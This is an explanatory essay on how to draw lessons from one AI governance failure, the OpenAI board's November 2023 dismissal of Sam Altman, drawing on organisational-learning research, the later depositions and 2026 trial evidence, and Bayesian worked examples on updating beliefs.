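# How to learn from a single AI governance failure

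## Why is it hard to learn from one failure?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him agreed to give up their seats.

AI governance covers the bodies and rules that keep AI developers in check, including company boards, safety committees, regulators, statutes and the policies that companies write for themselves. When one of these fails in public, investors, legislators and directors of other companies want a lesson from it, meaning a claim that acting differently in a specified kind of future case would give better results. They have very little evidence to work with, because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and open fights over who controls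 those companies are rare. One event may therefore have to support conclusions about a whole industry. Organisational researchers have studied the same problem for decades, mostly through air crashes, shuttle losses and sunken ships.

### Five questions that commentary runs together

OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit, which controlled a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Anyone who concludes that nonprofit boards should not control AI companies because this board bungled the dismissal has taken a view on five separate questions.

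1. *What happened?* Who decided what, on which day, and what did they know? Documents and testimony can answer this, sometimes years later.
2. *Why did it happen?* The directors' stated reasons are evidence, though people leave reasons out.
3. *Why did it end as it did?* The answer lies largely with people outside the boardroom, such as staff and investors, and with what they could threaten.
4. *Were the decisions reasonable at the time?* Only what the directors knew, or could have found out, counts here.
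5. *What should others now do?* This is a question about other companies, and no amount of evidence about OpenAI answers it alone.

A person can be right about some of these and wrong about others. The directors might have had excellent reasons for their decision and lost because they had no allies, or had poor reasons and won. Their defeat is therefore good evidence about the staff's bargaining power but weak evidence about the directors' reasons. Similarly, a board can make an unreasonable decision even when nothing is wrong with the structure that gave it the power to decide, in which case the remedy is better directors.

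### What counts as a governance failure

An AI governance failure happens when a body or rule that exists to oversee an AI developer does not do its job, by some stated standard. The definition needs a standard because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a failure took place.

OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. By that standard, the board failed as an overseer when it dismissed Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out, regardless of who was right about him. An investor may see the same five days as a narrow escape from ruin, because the staff stayed and the shares kept their value. More evidence about November 2023 will not settle this disagreement, which is about what the board was for.

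Even someone who judges the board by the overseer's standard has to decide when the failure happened. If the board's job is to be able to remove a chief executive, it failed when Altman came back. If the job includes preparing for the removal, it failed on the day it dismissed him. If the job includes knowing what the managers are doing, any failure may have come much earlier, and the dismissal may have been a late attempt to repair it. The remedies differ too, because stronger formal powers do little for a board that nobody keeps informed.

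### Making one event go further

People usually learn from experience by trying something several times under somewhat different conditions and seeing what changes. A single event doesn't allow that comparison, because all its features were present together. OpenAI had a nonprofit parent, a small board, staff with a financial stake, one very large corporate partner, a popular chief executive, and a public statement that gave few details. Any of these, alone or with others, might explain why the board lost the dispute. Six features make 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible combinations, and the event by itself is compatible with all of them. A second dispute, at a company whose staff held no shares, would let an analyst rule some out.

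Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how organisations in aviation and nuclear power examine each accident in great detail but have few accidents to examine. They may be unable to tell whether the conditions before an accident helped to cause it or merely coincided with it.

The classic treatment, *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), examines how organisations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history. It reviews two broad ways to learn more from limited history. Organisations can experience the event more richly, or they can simulate experience they never had.

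The obvious first step is to look at the event more closely. The five days at OpenAI contained many separate decisions, and an observer can check the consequences of each. *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009) adds that members of an organisation can do this while the event is still going on, by asking what it means today, what it will mean tomorrow and how their own response is changing what they believe. They then learn from the course of the event as well as from its result. But a closer look also turns up more possible causes. Adding a seventh feature to the original six raises the number of combinations from 63 to 127, unless the new detail also helps to rule some out.

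An organisation can also collect more interpretations of the same incident. People who lived through it often draw different lessons, and March and colleagues think this "mosaic of conflicting lessons" helps organisations learn. Beck and Plowman think most organisations waste these differences, because top managers decide what an event meant and everyone else acts on that decision. They propose that middle managers, who hear from people above and below them, draw out conflicting interpretations early and combine them later. Their example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, when, they say, middle managers had too little part in interpreting what was happening. The proposal is plausible, but a single disaster is weak evidence for it.

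People also disagree about whether an outcome was good, and March and colleagues want those disagreements in the open. Beck and Plowman quote them as saying that when such disagreements are visible, "organizations learn what they are". The quarrel between the overseer and the investor is an example. It shows what each of them thinks OpenAI is for, but not why the board lost.

Simulated experience comes partly from near misses, events that could have ended in failure but did not. Tamuz describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme to which pilots report dangerous incidents. After a crash, its analysts search the files for near accidents under similar conditions, so that they can consider the crash alongside many related events. Near misses are ambiguous, however. Sandman, in *Warning, or False Alarm?*, points out that safety professionals already know the behaviour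 is dangerous and have some idea how many near misses occur for each accident, so they see a near miss as a powerful reminder. A person without that knowledge can just as easily conclude that the safeguards work. A more basic obstacle with AI companies is that outsiders cannot count near misses they never hear about, and a board that settles a quarrel with its chief executive in private has little reason to tell anyone.

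The other source is imagination. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, for instance that the staff would have stayed calm if the directors had explained themselves on the first day. Causal explanations depend on such claims. "The board lost because it kept quiet" means little unless speaking up would have improved its chances. But nobody can observe the alternative, and someone who already favours a lesson can easily imagine a history that supports it.

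March and colleagues write that none of these methods is sure to produce agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even the organisation's survival.

### Valid lessons and shared lessons

March and colleagues expect learning to produce both agreement and valid knowledge, which are separate goals. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (Rerup and Zbaracki, 2021) defines a valid lesson as one that helps people understand, predict or control later events, and a shared lesson as one that is public, stable and common to the people concerned. The technical name for the second property is reliability, though a lesson can be reliable in this sense and still be false.

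Aviation offers an example of a valid lesson that was not shared. According to Tamuz, analysts at the reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the wake of Boeing 757s, where the air forms vortices like tornadoes lying on their sides. The pilots had been following at the prescribed distance, so that distance was evidently too short. The reports did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, and nobody took corrective action until wake turbulence had caused several accidents.

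The "lessons of Munich" are an example of the opposite. In 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year they were at war with him anyway. The moral that concessions only encourage an aggressor became widely accepted. Levy (1994) notes in *Learning and foreign policy* that Harry Truman invoked it over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and John Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis. An invasion, the nationalisation of a canal and the siting of nuclear missiles are very different problems. That three leaders used the same precedent shows how widely people shared the lesson, but it is hardly any evidence that the lesson fitted all three. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schön use March's term "superstitious learning" for the worst case, in which people accept a lesson that gets the cause wrong.

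It is hard to draw a lesson from one failure that is both stable and valid, partly because of timing. People can build rules and expectations around a lesson only if it stops changing, but it stays valid only if they revise it when better evidence arrives. Explanations of the OpenAI crisis circulated within days, while sworn testimony that could test them came out in 2025 and 2026. Anyone who settled on a lesson in 2023 gained early agreement but risked being wrong.

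Rerup and Zbaracki studied what four parties learned after the ferry *Estonia* sank in 1994, and found that the resulting knowledge was usually only partly valid and only partly shared. They don't consider this an inferior result, because different parties account for different aspects of the experience. That seems right as long as the parties keep arguing with one another, but it is less reassuring if one party can write the rules immediately.

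Agreement also does not last by itself. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that organisations go through cycles of learning and forgetting, whereas earlier research held that they either learn from their mistakes or do not. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), which reports the finding, names NASA and BP among the organisations that tend to repeat their mistakes.

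### Why people seldom learn from rare events

Besides the shortage of evidence, people's reactions to rare events make it hard to learn from them. In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, Starbuck (2009) describes how people see a rare event's peculiarities and the interference of outside forces, and both give them a reason to think the event has nothing to do with them. The OpenAI case is easy to dismiss this way, because a director at another company can correctly say that few companies are controlled by a nonprofit and that few chief executives could leave and take almost the whole staff with them.

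Rare events also make people uncertain. According to Starbuck, some reactions to this uncertainty are sensible, such as searching for more data and acting cautiously. Less sensible reactions are wishful thinking, biased probability estimates, playing to an audience and falling back on prior beliefs. He thinks the last matters most, since "people are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn".

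A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. Suppose that in October 2023 one observer saw a 90 per cent chance that a nonprofit board would give way to investors and staff, and another saw a 10 per cent chance. When a board did give way that November, the first observer had little to learn from it, while the second had a lot to learn but also more reason to look for something unusual about the case that would explain the result away.

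Starbuck concludes that people and organisations rarely learn effectively from rare events, though they can gain a good deal if they work at it. Christianson, Farkas and colleagues (2009) are more hopeful. They studied the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Museum, whose roof fell onto its collections in a snowstorm in 2003, and they argue that rare events prompt learning because they expose weaknesses. The two views can be reconciled. One collapse is enough to show that the roof could fall, and one case is enough to show that a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive can be unable to make the dismissal hold. But one case doesn't show how often boards would find themselves in that position.

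That difference appears throughout the field. Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009), in *Experiencing the Improbable*, distinguish two views of rare events. In the first, a rare event is a probability, usually calculated from how often such events occur. In the second, it is an occasion for interpretation, because its striking features prompt people to rethink how things work, however rarely it happens.

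Both views are hard to apply to OpenAI. A frequency depends on which cases are counted. If one counts only AI companies under nonprofit control whose boards have dismissed a chief executive, there may be a single case, and the rate of reversed dismissals is 100 per cent. If one counts every company that has ever dismissed a chief executive, the rate is close to zero, but hardly any of those companies resemble OpenAI. Interpreting the case without counting can explain convincingly how the board lost, but not how likely the same outcome is elsewhere. A director deciding what to do needs some understanding of both the causes and the likelihood.

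The director also needs to know the lesson's scope conditions, which are the circumstances that must hold for it to apply. For example, winning over the senior staff before dismissing a chief executive may be good advice if the staff can all leave together for another employer. If they can't, a board that follows the advice may only give the chief executive time to prepare. Stating the condition makes the lesson narrower and easier to test, but choosing the condition requires a view about what decided the outcome in November 2023.

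## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how did the evidence come out?

The public learned what happened at OpenAI in instalments, and the first of these, the directors' own announcement, explained almost nothing.

### What the board could do

OpenAI's nonprofit, founded in 2015, added the subsidiary in 2019. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft and the other investors had a claim on the subsidiary's profits, but neither they nor the staff could vote on who governed the nonprofit. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the crisis, reports that under the bylaws a majority of the directors could add or remove a director, and that the board answered only to itself.

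Six people sat on the board in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The independent directors, who held no shares, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independents removed Altman. A majority required four votes, so the plan needed all of them. The board had been larger, and Sutskever later testified that he had waited for a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about after several directors left.

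*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a commentary published on a Columbia law blog, argues that directors who doubted they could supervise the chief executive were doing their legal duty when they asked whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. Nobody has seriously disputed their power to dismiss him.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call while in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch the Formula One race. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), as 中国企业家杂志 (the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, 2026) summarises it.

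The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also took Brockman off the board but expected him to stay in his job. In their announcement (OpenAI, 2023), they anticipated "a seamless transition". Brockman resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers left the same day, including the director of research and the head of a team that evaluated risks from AI (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

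Over the weekend the directors came under pressure to reverse their decision. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever also said the directors talked briefly with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership.

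Murati soon began working to bring Altman back. On the night of Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, then announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group.

On Monday 20 November the staff circulated a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技 (the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng, 2026). Murati signed first. Sutskever, who three days earlier had told Altman he was fired, also signed and publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions.

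Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. He later testified that one of his conditions was replacing the old board with one that was "stable" and "would work with me". The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024) records that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Legally, the old board made all these decisions. According to California Insider, Altman said in court that it had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board.

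### The statement and the first leaks

For several days, the main public evidence of the directors' reasons was their own announcement. They wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's work. They gave no example, so everyone else had to guess what he had not been candid about. Directors who dismiss a chief executive have reasons to be brief, since a specific accusation could lead to a lawsuit and may expose the employees who complained.

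Within the week, reporters began to publish details, mostly from anonymous sources close to one side or the other. The New York Times reported on 21 November that Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board. She had co-written a paper, published that October, which praised Anthropic's approach to safety and seemed to criticise OpenAI's. The New Yorker added that Altman had approached other directors one by one about replacing her, and that some of them compared notes and felt he had misrepresented them as favouring her removal. A person familiar with Altman's side told the magazine that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone. In December, Time and the Washington Post reported that senior managers had complained to the board about Altman before the dismissal.

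These reports gave some detail to the charge of poor candour and attributed some of the complaints to the company's own managers. But readers could not tell how many separate sources the reports had, because two newspapers can seem to confirm each other when both have spoken to the same person.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board commissioned the only formal investigation. A special committee of directors hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board.

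WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The board had acted quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. According to OODAloop (2024), Taylor also said the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith.

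WilmerHale's most important finding for judging the decision was that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The second part is weaker than it sounds, because conduct mandates removal only when a board has no reasonable choice except to dismiss, and much conduct that would justify a dismissal falls short of that. Good Morning America nonetheless told its audience that, based on WilmerHale's findings, the removal "wasn't warranted", which is a much harsher verdict on the directors.

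WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the old board's decision and reasons. But the announcement described a "deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that there was no full inquiry. The two findings are consistent if "accurately" applies to the directors' reasons and not to their procedure.

The lawyers saw far more evidence than any journalist had, but they reported to directors who owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. Those directors had an interest in a result that let the company move on. On the same day, they declared full confidence in Altman, returned him to the board, and announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The directors' interest doesn't make the findings false, and the findings are more favorable to the old board than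 one might have expected. But OpenAI released only the summary and does not appear to have published a full report since, so outsiders cannot tell which incidents the lawyers examined or what they concluded about each.

### Toner's account and the books of 2025

In May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner gave the first detailed account by one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. She said that for years he had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that, after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the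 board.

Toner was defending a decision she had lost her board seat over, and her reputation depended on how the public saw it, but she made specific claims that others could contradict. Taylor's reply for OpenAI relied on the WilmerHale review, including its finding that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. When someone loses a board's trust by giving it wrong information about a safety process, a lawyer can classify the problem as one of trust and a director can remember it as one of safety.

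Two books followed in 2025, both by reporters who had long covered the company. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published an extract from hers in March that described Sutskever's part in the plan. Hao drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees. Much of her new material is about Murati and Sutskever, the two executives behind the complaints. She reported that Murati had told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). She also reported that Sutskever did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button". Fortune (2025) quotes both remarks.

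Authors want to sell books, and their sources were recalling events from one or two years earlier, knowing how they had turned out. Still, Hao interviewed so widely that she is unlikely to have simply repeated one camp's story. Lawyers soon tested some of Hagey's reporting more directly by asking Sutskever about it under oath.

### Sutskever's deposition

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Both sides' lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, and the transcript became public that autumn. He gave evidence of a dishonest chief executive, which Musk's lawyers wanted, and of a careless board, which OpenAI's lawyers wanted.

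Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the following May according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Both gave him reason to go easy on the company, so his criticism of Altman counts for somewhat more than it would from a witness with nothing to lose, and his criticism of the old board, which helped OpenAI's defence, counts for somewhat less. However, his new company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with OpenAI, which gave him a reason to criticise it.

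The most important document was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked for the memo, most likely through D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether he had screenshots. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a self-deleting email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". When asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

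Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did much of the story around them. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he did not check that with Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him.

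A more serious example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about taking the model through the internal board that reviewed safety before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had, and he recalled no discussion with the directors about it.

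Sutskever did not retract the memo's accusations. When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The accusations remain unconfirmed after the deposition, and many of them came from one person, Murati. The memo, the screenshots and the senior managers' complaints reported in the press in 2023 may largely go back to her, so they may not count as separate pieces of evidence.

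Sutskever described the process before the dismissal as "rushed", which he attributed to the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had nonetheless considered removing Altman for at least a year. He declined to call this planning, because removal had not seemed feasible until the board's membership changed.

The lawyers read him two passages from Hagey's extract, for which he said he had not been a source. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the right balance on the board, but corrected her report that he had expected employees to cheer. "I had not expected them to cheer," he said, but he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. The correction is useful evidence of what one of the four decision-makers believed beforehand, and it matches WilmerHale's finding that the old board did not foresee the upheaval. However, he was speaking from memory, almost two years after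 he had seen the staff revolt.

Sutskever's most contested testimony concerned Anthropic. He said that on the Saturday, or the Sunday at the latest, Toner told the other directors of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know who had approached whom. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever opposed the idea, while the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all as he recalled it. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner publicly denied his account. Sutskever repeated at the trial that the directors had met Anthropic about a merger, but this doesn't independently corroborate his earlier testimony.

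### The trial of 2026

In January 2026 the court unsealed more depositions, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in late April. The jurors heard several central witnesses only on video, in segments the lawyers had selected.

Murati's testimony, which the court played on 6 May, mattered most because so much of the earlier evidence had come through her. She said Altman told one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite", undermined her and set executives against one another. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she also said he had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. The public now had a first-hand account, given under oath, of what Altman said to her and no longer depended on Sutskever's version.

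Yet Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She feared that the company would fall apart. But Sutskever told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Toner, in a deposition, described Murati as someone who waited to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind. Field (2026) writes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story". Murati could have both distrusted Altman and thought his sudden removal a disaster, but it remains unclear when she moved from the first concern to the second. Murati, who now runs her own AI company, told a conference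 in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted.

The two former directors' testimony stayed close to what they had said in 2023. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner said the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". She said the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his worries. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that she said stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. She said the nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) gives the fullest account of her testimony.

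Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023 and had no part in the dismissal, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony supports Toner's 2024 account of the release. However, Zilis was hardly neutral in Musk's lawsuit, because she works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children.

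Altman testified on 12 May and denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he spoke of "misunderstandings". Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied, misled or deceived. Altman disagreed. The Mendocino Voice reports that he would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and that he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He had more to lose than any other witness, since Musk was asking the court to remove him. His wording is also close to WilmerHale's, and both sides can accept "a breakdown in trust" because the phrase does not say who caused it.

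Altman came close to agreeing with his critics about the board's defeat. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, he had said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure".

The verdict of 18 May settled none of these disputes. The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued after a three-year time limit had run out. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the time-limit questions on their form and did not decide the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal.

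Even a verdict on the merits would have settled little about Altman's dismissal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. The events of November 2023 were introduced as evidence about Altman's character and the nonprofit's control. A jury could have found for either side without deciding why four directors dismissed him or whether they were right to. Citing the verdict as a vindication of Altman, or the testimony as proof against him, therefore claims more than the trial could establish.

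### Established, disputed and unknown

In the table, "established" means that documents or witnesses from opposing sides agree.

| Question | Status | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who removed Altman, and could they? | Established | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner did, and they had the legal power. |
| What reason did they give? | Established | He was not consistently candid with the board. Toner and McCauley gave the same reason under oath. |
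| Did senior managers complain beforehand? | Established | Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, largely from material that Murati gave him. |
| How careful was the process? | Established | It was quick, with no full inquiry and no hearing for Altman. WilmerHale and Sutskever agree on the haste. |
| Did the directors foresee the revolt? | Established | WilmerHale found that they did not expect to destabilise the company, and Sutskever expected no strong feeling among staff. |
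| Did Altman deceive the board? | Disputed | Toner and Sutskever say he lied, and McCauley doubted what he told the board. Altman says there were misunderstandings. |
| Did safety play a part? | Disputed | WilmerHale found no concern about product safety behind the decision. Toner says Altman misinformed the board about safety processes. |
| What did Murati want? | Disputed | She says she wanted Altman to stay. Sutskever says they had long discussed removing him. |
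| What happened with Anthropic? | Disputed | Sutskever describes merger talks that Toner and others favoured. Toner denies his account. |
| Did the independent directors check the memo's claims? | Unknown | Sutskever left several unchecked and does not know what the others did. |
| What did WilmerHale conclude about each incident? | Unknown | OpenAI published only a summary. |
| Would OpenAI have collapsed without Altman? | Unknown | Murati and other executives thought so, but the board gave way before anyone could find out. |

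## How far should one event change what we believe?

People can agree on every established fact about the November 2023 crisis and still disagree about how much to infer from it about other AI companies. In January 2024, a blogger in the effective altruism movement argued that a dramatic event should usually change our beliefs very little.

### The case for small changes

Most kinds of disaster happen at some rate. A sensible person estimates that rate in advance and takes the precautions it justifies. When a disaster happens, it adds one case to the record, so precautions that were right the day before are probably still about right. Someone who suddenly wants to change everything either never thought about the risk or is reacting to the shock.

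The argument is strongest when applied to decisions. If a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe per decade would justify closing down a line of research, a 20 per cent chance almost certainly would too, so whether the catastrophe has just happened should hardly affect the decision.

The blogger used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example, suggesting that someone who had studied smaller terrorist attacks beforehand could have predicted that an enormous one would come every few decades. Clauset and Woodard (2012) had already tried something similar in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, removed 11 September so that it could not influence the result, and fitted several curves to the deadlier attacks that remained. The curves implied an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one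 attack that large over the whole period, and the result held up when they used only data from before 1999. The attacks were therefore not statistically freakish, even though they killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest.

A *Discussion* (2014) of Clauset and Woodard's paper points out that a probability of 11 to 35 per cent over forty years sounds ominous, while the equivalent daily probability, around 1 in 100,000, sounds harmless. It adds that neither figure is much use to someone making a decision. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard defend the basic idea of estimating the probability of very large events from the frequency of much smaller ones.

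That idea is hard to apply to AI companies, because nobody has a list of thousands of smaller disputes between AI boards and their chief executives. Anyone estimating in October 2023 how often such boards lose control would have had to rely mostly on judgement.

### Working through the arithmetic

The blogger supported the argument with a calculation about pandemics that start with a laboratory leak. Suppose there are only two theories. Under one, the chance of such a pandemic is 33 per cent per decade, and under the other it is 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely can work out what to expect as follows.

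1. *Before the decade begins.* The forecast is the average of the two rates: 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.215, or 21.5 per cent.
2. *If a leak causes a pandemic.* Multiply the prior for each theory by the probability it gave to the event. This gives 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165 and 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 0.215, gives new probabilities of about 77 and 23 per cent.
3. *The new forecast.* Weighting the two rates by these probabilities gives 0.77 × 0.33 + 0.23 × 0.10, or about 28 per cent for the next decade.
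4. *If no leak causes a pandemic.* The products are 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.335 and 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The theories now have probabilities of about 43 and 57 per cent, and the forecast is just under 20 per cent.

The event was 3.3 times as probable under the high-rate theory as under the other, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It raised the odds of the high-rate theory from even to better than three to one, a large change for one event, but it raised the forecast only from 21.5 to 28 per cent. The event should therefore change our view of which theory is right much more than our prediction of what will happen next.

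The forecast moves so little partly because the example allows only two theories. No number of pandemics could push it above 33 per cent, because neither theory has a higher rate. Someone who also thought a 70 per cent rate was a serious possibility would have raised their forecast more.

The calculation also assumes that everyone knows what happened. If the evidence leaves only a 60 per cent chance that a pandemic came from a laboratory, the forecast should be a weighted average of the two results, 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 20, or about 25 per cent. Many proposed lessons from OpenAI also depend on uncertain facts. Anyone who counts the case as an example of a chief executive deceiving a board has to allow for Altman's denial.

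### How firm is the prior?

Two people can make the same forecast with very different amounts of evidence behind it. Statisticians often describe a person's uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where *a* and *b* work like counts of earlier cases in which the event did and did not happen. The forecast is a / (a + b). Each new case adds one to *a* if the event happens and one to *b* if it doesn't.

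Suppose a case is an AI company's board dismissing its chief executive, and the event is that the dismissal is reversed.

| Prior | Forecast before | After one reversal | After one dismissal that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4) | 20% | 33% | 17% |
| Beta(10, 40) | 20% | 22% | 20% |

Both people start with a forecast of 20 per cent. The first person's prior, Beta(1, 4), is equivalent to five earlier cases, so one reversal raises the forecast to 2/6, or about 33 per cent. The second person's prior, Beta(10, 40), is equivalent to fifty, so the same reversal raises the forecast only to 11/51, or about 22 per cent. The advice to change one's mind only a little suits the second person.

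Few people can claim that much evidence about AI boards, because fifty comparable cases do not exist. Dismissals in other industries count in full only if AI companies work the same way, and the OpenAI crisis put that in doubt. A prior closer to Beta(1, 4) therefore seems more reasonable. With that prior, one event changes the forecast by a fairly large amount, but confidence in the result is low. The new forecast of 33 per cent has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, and a single dismissal that held would lower it to 29 per cent. People who change their minds a lot in response to OpenAI should expect to do so again after the next case.

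The choice of earlier cases can matter even more than these examples suggest. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used four statistical models to estimate how much the accident changed the rate of core meltdowns. Their data covered ten meltdowns, including Fukushima, over about 14,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The estimated rate rose by 8 per cent after Fukushima in a simple average of past accidents, and by the same amount in a model that started from engineers' earlier risk estimates. It more than tripled in a model that allowed reactors to become safer over time. In a model that gave recent accidents more weight than old ones, it rose to about 44 times its previous level, although the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten.

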